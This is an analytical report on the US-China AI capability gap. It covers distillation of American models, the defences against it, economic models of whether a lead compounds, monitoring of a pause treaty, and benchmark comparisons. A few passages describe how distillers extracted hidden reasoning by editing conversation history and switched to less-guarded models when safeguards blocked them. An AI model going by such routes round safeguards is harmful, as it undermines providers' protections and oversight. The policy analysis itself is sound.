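A follower that only copies will stay behind. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The follower needs four months to collect a new model's outputs and train on them, and its copy scores 2 points below the original. By then the leader has gained almost 5 more points, so the gap is nearly 7 points and the lag is a little under six months. If the leader's pace doubles, the gap grows to about 11 points, but the lag falls slightly, to about five months. Distillation thus ties the follower's progress to the leader's, so the lag in months stays roughly the same while the gap in ability widens if the leader speeds up.

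To overtake the leader in this example, the follower would have to gain more than 7 points from its own research in four months, while the leader gains fewer than 5 from its research. A follower that could do this would be doing faster research than the leader, and distillation would save it the work of rediscovering what the leader already knew.

A student model can overtake its teacher more easily in a single field than in all fields at once. In fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, the student can keep improving through reinforcement learning after it has nothing left to copy. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, while preparing its GLM-5.3 model, took hacking skills from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the results.

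A lead gained this way might not last, because the former leader can copy too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that now build products on open Chinese models. Models the leader holds back are also harder to distil, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

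### What would happen if the leader slowed down

Advocates of slower AI development have a particular reason to care how much of the follower's ability comes from distilling the leader's models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider a plan in which American companies slow down together even though no agreement with China is possible. They argue that the gap after the slowdown would matter more for such a plan than today's lag.

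One analysis divides China's AI capability into homegrown and US-derived. Homegrown capability comes from China's own chips, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models in research.

Two followers with the same lag can catch up at very different rates once the leader stops advancing. Suppose each is 7 points behind and gains 14 points a year. The first gains 12 of those points from its own work, while the second gains only 3 that way and the rest from American sources. If the leader halts and also cuts off every American source, the first follower catches up in 7 months and the second in 28. If the leader halts but leaves its models open to distillation, the second follower can quickly copy most of the ability it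 still lacks, but after that it advances at only 3 points a year.

The two groups are hard to separate. A smuggled chip may run an original Chinese experiment, and a Chinese researcher may use Claude to test an idea that no American has had. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to collect training data, develop training environments and study model design. Losing access could therefore slow homegrown research too.

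The two governments have different evidence about how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Chinese companies know what they trained on, while American companies can see some of what rivals took but not how much it helped. An American government that believes China depends heavily on distillation will think a slowdown is fairly safe without a treaty, and so will demand more in exchange for signing one. A Chinese government that knows its companies could manage without American models will see no reason to make those concessions, but may struggle to prove its companies' independence without revealing how they train their models.

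tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is easier to stop than most of the other American sources.

### Defences and what they cost

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, tries to trace them to one organisation, and bans them together. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful as training data than the original. With Fable 5.1, it stopped letting new API accounts edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal the hidden reasoning. People whose accounts look suspicious may have to prove their identity.

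Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that the company's newer methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the company measured this reduction in reasoning tokens.

Measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the automatic filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but Anthropic may charge for a blocked request that gets no answer. At that rate, ten million legitimate requests could produce up to 10,000 false alarms. Honest developers also lose access to the full reasoning, which could help them find out why an agent failed.

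A large cut in stolen data may not greatly reduce what the follower learns. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is still about 1.5 million, and distillers keep everything they collected earlier. They can also turn to a less guarded model. Zhipu first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the rival American model and an older Claude. One company's defences may therefore achieve little until its competitors adopt similar ones.

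There is no clear sign yet that the defences have slowed Chinese developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days after Anthropic announced its results, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. Moonshot must have collected most of the model's training data before then, while the new defences were still being introduced. Any effect should appear first in models that Chinese companies began training after October 2026.

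## Models that set widening forces against catching-up forces

Several researchers have built mathematical models of how strong compounding and erosion must be for a lead to grow or fade. The answer depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

### How a small disagreement about rates becomes a large one about outcomes

The simplest model needs one equation. If *G* is the capability gap, then

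yearly change in *G* = (*a* − *d*) × *G*

Here *a* is the rate at which a lead reinforces itself, for example because better AI speeds up research, and *d* is the rate at which diffusion closes it. (This *d* is unrelated to the discount in the bargaining models.) The gap grows exponentially if *a* is larger than *d* and shrinks exponentially if *a* is smaller.

Suppose both governments put *a* at 0.5 a year. The leader thinks *d* is 0.3, so the net rate is +0.2. The follower thinks *d* is 0.7, so the net rate is −0.2. The leader expects the gap in five years to be 2.7 times its present size, and the follower expects 0.37 times. A gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index would become about 22 points in the leader's forecast and 3 in the follower's.

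Waiting a few months would hardly help settle the argument. After half a year, the leader forecasts a gap of 8.8 points and the follower forecasts 7.2, a difference that ordinary testing errors could hide. The disagreement is much larger after two years, when the forecasts are about 12 points and 5.

The equation leaves out advantages that do not depend on the size of the gap, such as a larger supply of chips. Suppose these add 2 points a year while the net rate is −0.2. The gap then moves towards 10 points and stays there, because at that size the negative net rate removes the same 2 points a year that the advantages add. A lead can therefore last indefinitely without compounding, as long as these advantages continue.

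### Sytsma's three gaps

Sytsma applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. The RAND model includes three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI technology (*x*), in how widely their economies use it, which Sytsma calls deployment (*z*), and in the hardware that runs it (*h*). These gaps, together with ordinary capital, determine the gap in income. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower.

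After a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which the leader enjoys extra advantages that then fade, the gaps follow three rules:

- change in *x* = *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z* − *τ* × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if any)
- change in *h* = *μ* × (the income gap) + *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h*

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
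|---|---|---|
| *λ*<sub>x</sub> | How fast a technology gap feeds itself (positive) or fades (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*<sub>z</sub> | How fast a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*<sub>h</sub> | How fast a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How strongly extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
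| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The parameter *λ*<sub>x</sub> corresponds to *a* − *d* in the simple equation. At −0.14, diffusion would halve a technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive, the gap adds to its own growth, and the system always diverges within the ranges Sytsma considers.

Even when *λ*<sub>x</sub> is negative, a lead can grow by going round a loop. Better technology leads to wider use, and the experience gained from wider use improves the technology. When hardware is plentiful, a lead grows in this way if

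*βρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the product of the rates at which the two gaps fade. Dividing the left by the right gives the technology lead that a lead of 1 can sustain through the loop. If the result is above 1, the loop sustains a larger lead than the one it started with.

Hardware is short, in this model, when the leader's advantage in deployment is bigger than its advantage in hardware. Any further growth in useful deployment then has to wait for more hardware, so the loop runs through income. Better technology raises income, income pays for hardware, and hardware allows the wider use that improves technology. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

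*βμ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*)

The extra *μ* on the right is there because hardware also earns income that pays for more hardware, which offsets some of its decay.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several cases. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and advantages fade quickly. In the "development flywheel", advantages also fade quickly, but use and technology reinforce each other very strongly. In the "stable gap", both forces are moderate. The table shows the left side of each condition divided by the right, using Sytsma's values.

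| Case | Hardware plentiful | Hardware short |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.08 | (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.25 × 0.24) = 0.008 |
| Development flywheel | (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 20 | (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1) = 4.5 |
| Stable gap | (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.15 × 0.15) = 3.6 | (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.15 × 0.10) = 0.67 |

The gap shrinks in the scaling wall case and widens in the flywheel case, whether or not hardware is scarce. In the stable gap case, the outcome depends on hardware. The gap would double about every five years if hardware were plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the gap shrinks, but halving it takes about 32 years, so it looks permanent over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. Hardware does become scarce in this case, because the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap. The same moderate assumptions about technology can therefore support a forecast of either a growing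 or a fading lead, depending on whether the leader can build data centres fast enough.

### What the simulations found

Since most of these values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges above. Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining runs diverged so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. The roughly four fifths of runs that diverged therefore include many in which a government might hardly notice the lead.

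Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had positive technology feedback. Nearly all the others reached it by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two relied on the flywheel alone, because a shortage of hardware soon limits growth in use. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with positive technology feedback and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's own summary.

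Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income had reached five times its own. In the more forceful of two strategies, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of the runs without positive technology feedback, but in only 11.5 percent of those with it. The milder strategy, which limits where the leader can sell its AI, prevented such a gap in 19.3 percent of the runs without feedback and 0.8 percent of those with it. Strong denial prevented it in about a quarter of the runs with feedback if the follower acted earlier, while the lead was still small.

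The contrast between 92.8 and 11.5 percent partly reflects how strong Sytsma allowed the policy to be. Strong denial lowers *λ*<sub>x</sub> by 0.06. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 0.5, it will still be positive 88 percent of the time after that reduction. A policy that lowered it by 0.3 would do far better, but it is not clear what such a policy would be. The 92.8 percent also comes from only about 80 runs, and the follower in these runs has powers that China mostly lacks, because Washington currently restricts Beijing's supply of chips rather than the reverse.

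### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma picks values of *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value leads to divergence. Because 62.5 percent of that range is positive, the choice of range alone makes at least 62.5 percent of the runs diverge. The simulations therefore do not show that a lead in AI has an 80 percent chance of growing.

The share of runs that converge depends on the range from which *λ*<sub>x</sub> is drawn. A little over half of the runs with negative *λ*<sub>x</sub> converged. If the range had ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and about 40 percent of all runs would have converged instead of about 20 percent. The model provides no basis for choosing between the two upper limits.

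The upper limit depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automating research might quadruple that rate, adding 3 × 1.4. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after the follower imitates it. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed remained, the limit would be about 0.2. A Chinese official who expects fast imitation would therefore reject the range, regardless of the results.

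This step also has a technical problem. The calculation gives the amount that faster research would add to the logarithmic gap each year, but the model uses it as a rate that multiplies the gap. The two are the same only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the model makes self-reinforcement stronger than the underlying estimate implies.

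Sytsma describes the results as structural patterns rather than calibrated forecasts. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners never lose control of it. The model leaves out allies and third countries, and it measures income rather than military power. These simplifications do not all favour one side. For example, allies might help a follower catch up, but they might also give a leader more customers and chips.

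### If catching up gets easier as the gap grows

Sytsma keeps *λ*<sub>x</sub> constant, so diffusion removes the same proportion of a large gap as of a small one. Catching up may become easier as a follower falls further behind, because there is more to copy and the older discoveries are better known. Sytsma notes that fewer combinations of parameter values would then lead to divergence, and that gaps that grow without limit under a constant *λ*<sub>x</sub> would stop growing at some very large size.

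Suppose the net rate in the simple equation is +0.2 when the gap is tiny but falls by 0.01 for each point of the gap. An 8-point gap then grows at a rate of 0.12, and at 20 points the net rate reaches zero and the gap stops growing. Both sides are right if the leader expected its lead to widen and the follower expected the widening to end, but they could still disagree about whether a 20-point lead is enough to dominate the follower.

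There is some evidence that lagging developers improve more. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares the scores of developers' models in different categories before and after each new release. It reports a coefficient of 0.48 (standard error about 0.12), meaning that a developer 10 points further behind the best rival in a category gains about 4.8 points more with its next release. The effect is strongest for models with low overall scores.

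This is evidence that catch-up happens, but it doesn't show that developers close a larger proportion of the gap when the gap is larger. Part of the effect could also be luck, because a developer whose last model scored unusually badly in one category will probably do better next time without learning from anyone. The study also compares developers rather than countries, and some of those developers may belong to the same country.

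### Why a follower slows down as it gets close

In Sytsma's model, a lead can feed itself. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, instead looks closely at where the follower's progress comes from. It has two sources:

follower's progress = own research + *δ* × (the gap)

The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. A follower that is far behind has plenty to learn from the leader. It has less to learn as it gets closer, and once it draws level it advances only through its own research.

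In a simplified version, both sides advance by 1 unit a month and the follower is 6 units, or six months, behind. The follower gets 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which shrinks as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would at its initial pace. It covers the first 3 units in about four months, but by then diffusion has fallen to 0.4 units a month, so the last 3 units take more than eight months.

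The general formula, when the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *s* and the gap starts at *G*<sub>0</sub>, is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*<sub>0</sub>/*s*) / *δ*

In the example *δ* is 0.133, so the formula gives ln 5 divided by 0.133, or 12 months. This time is longer than the original lag unless diffusion contributes nothing, which is one way the forward-looking gap can be longer than the calendar lag.

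Gan's full model is set in a future period when AI takes over AI research, so each side's own research also speeds up as its models improve and its chip supply grows. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. For both numbers to hold, the follower must get 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

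Gan took both the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimated them by judgment. The 81 percent is therefore calculated from those estimates and does not measure how much China learns from the United States. The result is sensitive to both inputs. In the simplified version, if the follower still needs 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 percent of its progress when it starts four months behind and 58 percent when it starts eight months behind.

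Even with a model as good as the leader's, the calibrated follower's own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so this speed corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's research compute. Astral Codex Ten's estimate for late 2025 gave China about a tenth of American computing power, which would allow about 32 percent of the leader's speed under the same assumption. A follower with that much compute would need less help from diffusion and would catch up sooner.

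Gan's results for stronger followers show how much this matters. All of them start six months behind.

| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 81 percent | 12.0 months |
| 27 percent | 61 percent | 9.1 months |
| 42 percent | 41 percent | 7.6 months |
| 100 percent (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months |

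A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips falls between the second and third rows, so it would need roughly eight or nine months. With equal compute, the follower needs less than six months because it has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

Gan shows that a leader can slow its research and still stay ahead for good, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Against the weak follower in the base case, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50 percent it uses for research at full speed. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's research compute, the leader would need about 5 percent. But a leader that does only the minimum ends up with almost no lead, so it has no time to react if the follower suddenly speeds up.

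Suppose the leader in the simplified version doubles its pace to 2 units a month while the follower's own research stays the same. The gap grows from 6 units to 13.5 and then stops growing, because diffusion increases with the gap. The lag rises only from 6 months to 6.75, and it settles below 7.5 months however fast the leader goes. This model cannot produce a runaway lag, because a follower with a fixed *δ* learns more as the gap widens.

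That conclusion depends on the leader being unable to keep its discoveries secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes another model in which small developers catch up because everyone benefits from better algorithms and hardware. According to the paper, catching up could become much slower if a leading company kept its innovations to itself. Small developers would still catch up eventually, as long as some progress was shared, but that may be too late for a government worried about the next five years.

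### Why a pause becomes harder to sustain

In Gan's model, a seemingly fair freeze that keeps the capability gap as it was on the day of signing still lets a follower that cheats catch up faster the longer it has waited. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a follower that secretly restarted its research later would have more chips to use. It would need 12 months to pass the frozen leader if it restarted at once, 8.6 months after a year of honest compliance, and 5.7 months after two years.

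The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond. Gan uses invented payoffs to estimate when the agreement stops being worthwhile. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not react in time. A country that is caught in time goes back to the race and gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Cheating is no better than complying once *q* is at least 32 percent.

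When inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheat, fairly light monitoring gives them that 32 percent chance. The monitoring lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, but it is still worthwhile because the pause is worth 1.5 more than the race. With less time, inspectors must work faster to have the same chance. When only 6.9 months remain, monitoring lowers the payoff by 1.5, which cancels the pause's advantage. In Gan's base case this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

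That date is an illustration, not a forecast. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would be sustainable through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, no pause could start. If the follower's own research ran at 27 percent of the leader's speed instead of 13 percent, the date would be month 8.0, and at 42 percent it would be month 2.5. China's position with a tenth of the leader's chips would again fall between the last two cases.

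Gan's standard for deterrence, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat, is also rather low, and a nervous government might want better odds. If both countries insisted on an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat within 12 months, monitoring would cost each of them about 3.6 in Gan's units, far more than the pause is worth. Being overtaken for a time may not be a disaster, however. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and passes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the end of the race first after it restarts.

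As long as computing power keeps growing, the trend toward shorter response times is more certain than any of these dates. A treaty could counteract that trend by limiting the growth of computing power too.

### When rivals' improvements help each other

In the models discussed so far, improvements spread only from leader to follower. But American companies also learn from Chinese research and build on Chinese open models, so some improvements spread back to the leader. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies what happens when several research groups or countries pass improvements to one another.

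Burtsev borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size in the next round of development. Burtsev's reproduction number is

*R* = *χg*/*σ*

Here *g* is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and other bottlenecks and reaches the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further discoveries get harder. Small improvements grow from round to round if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

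Two countries can together pass this threshold when neither could alone. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit in either country produces 0.8 units there in the next round and 0.3 units in the other country. Without exchange, the effect shrinks to about 0.1 units after ten rounds. With exchange, the combined effect across both countries is 1.1 units in the next round and about 2.6 units after ten.

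The lead from the improvement fades at the same time. The country that made the discovery starts 1 unit ahead. After one round it has 0.8 units and the other country has 0.3, so the lead is 0.5 units. After two rounds the lead is 0.25 units, and it keeps halving each round. In this example AI progress accelerates while the lead shrinks, so evidence of self-amplifying research would not by itself show that the leader is pulling away.

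If the follower copies the leader but produces nothing the leader can use, the leader still gets only 0.8 units back from each unit, and the combined system does not amplify itself. The leader's dependence on its rival therefore matters as much as the reverse. If both sides benefit from the exchange, a leader that cuts it off may preserve its lead but slow its own progress.

Burtsev compares three hypothetical arrangements. In an open group of developers, none can sustain amplification alone, but they exchange a lot. In a closed group, the leading laboratory is just at 1, the threshold for sustaining amplification alone, and shares little, so the laboratories gradually diverge. In a global competition between blocs, each bloc is below 1, but exchange between them raises the combined number to about 1.15.

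| Arrangement | Years until the first actor reaches AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open group | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Global competition reaches AGI soonest because Burtsev assumes that rivalry increases research effort by a fifth. The open group puts in a fifth less effort than normal, but it moves from AGI to superintelligence fastest because its members help each other so much. Burtsev chose all the reproduction numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and set the timescale so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any self-improvement. The years in the table are therefore not predictions of what the United States and China will do.

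### What could narrow the disagreement

The three models answer somewhat different questions, and each author has filled a large gap in the evidence with an assumption.

| | Sytsma | Gan | Burtsev |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can speed up the leader | The lead itself, through technology, use and income | More chips and better models of its own | Its own improvements and those of rivals |
| How the follower catches up | Gaps fade at a constant rate, which other forces can outweigh | Its own research, plus a fixed fraction of the gap each month | Improvements that pass from one actor to another |
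| Main untested assumption | The range of technology feedback | A 12-month catch-up time | Every reproduction number |

Better data on research inside AI companies would help to estimate how strong the widening forces are. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over 14 points, or about a year of progress at the recent pace, a 9 percent gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.3, compared with 7 for a 15 percent gain.

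Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research has probably not reached self-sustaining acceleration, but they see signs that the 9 percent has been rising. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures could put limits on *a*, the rate of self-reinforcement, but not on how much of the leader's progress reaches the follower.

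Evidence on diffusion is harder to interpret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from those that belong to one. Over the period it covers, shared improvements reduced the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.5, but developers differed by factors of up to 61. The paper concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, which would support a smaller *δ*.

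The same paper attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute, whereas Kaplan credits better algorithms. They may be describing different periods or companies, but which factor matters more affects how much a lead depends on secrecy.

A sudden change in the flow of knowledge would test Gan's 81 percent more directly. If American companies cut off most of what their rivals learn from them, and Chinese progress slowed by four fifths, that would be strong evidence for the figure. A slowdown of a tenth would mean the figure was much too high. Researchers would have to allow for models already in training by then, and for ideas that kept spreading through papers and people.

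A period in which the leader speeds up could also help to distinguish the models. The gap would widen at first in both Gan's model and Sytsma's. In the simplified version of Gan's model, where the leader's pace doubles, the gap grows by about 4 units in the first six months and about 2 in the next six, as diffusion catches up. If a lead helps the leader pull further ahead and nothing else changes, the gap grows more in the second six months than in the first. A year of widening would therefore fit either forecast, and to tell them apart the two governments would need to know whether the widening was slowing.

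## What the measured gap between US and Chinese models shows

The best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones since 2023, usually by several months. The lag has grown and shrunk without a clear trend, and in 2026 some measurements seemed to show it shrinking at almost the same time as others seemed to show it growing.

### From 2023 to the end of 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on its index and works out how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, this calendar lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

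The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. It then shrank quickly. On a different index, Raschka finds that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared in January 2025. But in December 2025, Chinese developers still had no model that scored higher than OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

By then the gap was about 9 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145.3. These scores are estimates, and the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. But several other Chinese models scored within a point of Qwen3-Max, so a large error in the gap is less likely than that interval suggests.

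### The summer of 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. In mid-June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu scored 51 on it. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, scored 57 on its release in mid-July. Only two US models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59), scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 13 points above Moonshot's previous model and is nearly three times its size.

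ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The June figure predates Kimi K3 and reflects the success of GLM-5.2.

ChinaTechNews does not explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the percentage. Percentage gaps are hard to interpret anyway, because they depend on where the scale starts. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max were also about 6 percent apart on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, when Chinese models were at least eight months behind.

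On July 22 Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" for the first time. Kimi K3 appeared only five weeks after Fable 5, but it was not as good. scaling01 points out that it beat Fable 5 on only 12 benchmarks, even among the 35 that Moonshot chose to publish. By Raschka's comparison, it was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July.

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3's hacking skills together and found a larger gap (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on an exploit-writing test. The governments also had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack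 in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The simulated network had no defenders. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

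The published findings give scores but no lag in months. The six-month figure people attribute to them comes from Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire reads the assessment as placing Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking, and estimates that China is staying six to eight months behind in general. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* supports the hacking figure. It finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, matches the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

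### Why the gap seemed to close and widen at once

By September Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index, behind new American models. ABC News reported this in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), under a headline about China closing the gap. In early December Qi asked why the Americans had pulled ahead again. At that time Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47.

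| Time in 2026 | Figures that suggest a small gap | Figures that suggest a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| July | 3 points on the Intelligence Index | About six months in hacking, on McGuire's reading |
| September | China "closes the technology gap", in the headline | Kimi K3 down from third to ninth |
| November and December | 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 18 points on the Intelligence Index |

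Part of the explanation is the timing of releases. The calendar lag grows by one day every day until a new Chinese record cuts it all at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. If no other Chinese model overtook Kimi K3 in the meantime, the lag by Raschka's method grew from 95 days in late July to 194 on November 3, then fell to 64 the next day.

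American releases affect the gap in points but not the calendar lag, which depends only on when an American model first matched the best Chinese one. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the gap in points grew immediately and the lag stayed the same. A sudden American advance therefore shows up in the lag only once Chinese developers have taken unusually long to match it.

The scores that Raschka uses illustrate this. They come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which the firm designed to stay comparable over the years. No public American model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 before September 1. By December Fable 5.2 had 368, a lead of 31 points, though the lag was still only three months.

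#### The October revision of the index

The Intelligence Index, unlike the Progress Index, changes its tests as models improve. An earlier revision replaced tests that had become too easy to separate the best models, and top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis made further changes in June and September 2026 and introduced version 5 at the end of October. Qi notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world under the previous version.

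The new version gives coding, science, office work and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. Several of its tests use questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private. In the largest coding test, a model gets no credit for a task if it fails any essential check, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Scoring of this kind can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in scores. Suppose each task has ten essential checks. A model that passes each check 98 percent of the time will complete about 82 percent of tasks, while one that passes each check 93 percent of the time will complete about 48 percent.

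The change from 3 points in July to 18 in December therefore does not show that the gap grew sixfold. Raschka (2026), in notes to a gallery of AI models, warns that comparing scores across versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop from fourth to twelfth place also has more than one cause. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all came out after the revision and would have pushed it down at least three places under either version.

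Qi defends the revision because it measures whether a model can finish hard software and research tasks, which matters more than how many questions it can answer. This is a good reason to take the 18 points seriously, because those tasks also matter most for speeding up AI research.

#### Private tests and private models

Chinese models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models, were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. A shift towards private tests would then lower Chinese models' scores even if the models hadn't changed.

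All these measurements leave out unreleased models, as Raschka notes. If American companies used each new model for two months before releasing it, while Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a public lag of three months would mean a lag of five months between the models that each side's researchers are using. This internal lag matters more for recursive self-improvement, but outsiders can't measure it.

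### Observations that would separate the forecasts

People who expect a lead to erode and people who expect it to compound can both explain a single month's figures, but they make different predictions about four things that researchers could track over several years.

| What to observe | Prediction if the lead erodes | Prediction if the lead compounds | Can outsiders observe it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
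| The lag as American progress speeds up | Stays about the same or shrinks | Grows from one Chinese release to the next | Yes, for public models |
| The time China needs to reproduce a particular ability | Stays at some months or gets shorter | Gets longer | Yes, if someone repeats the same test |
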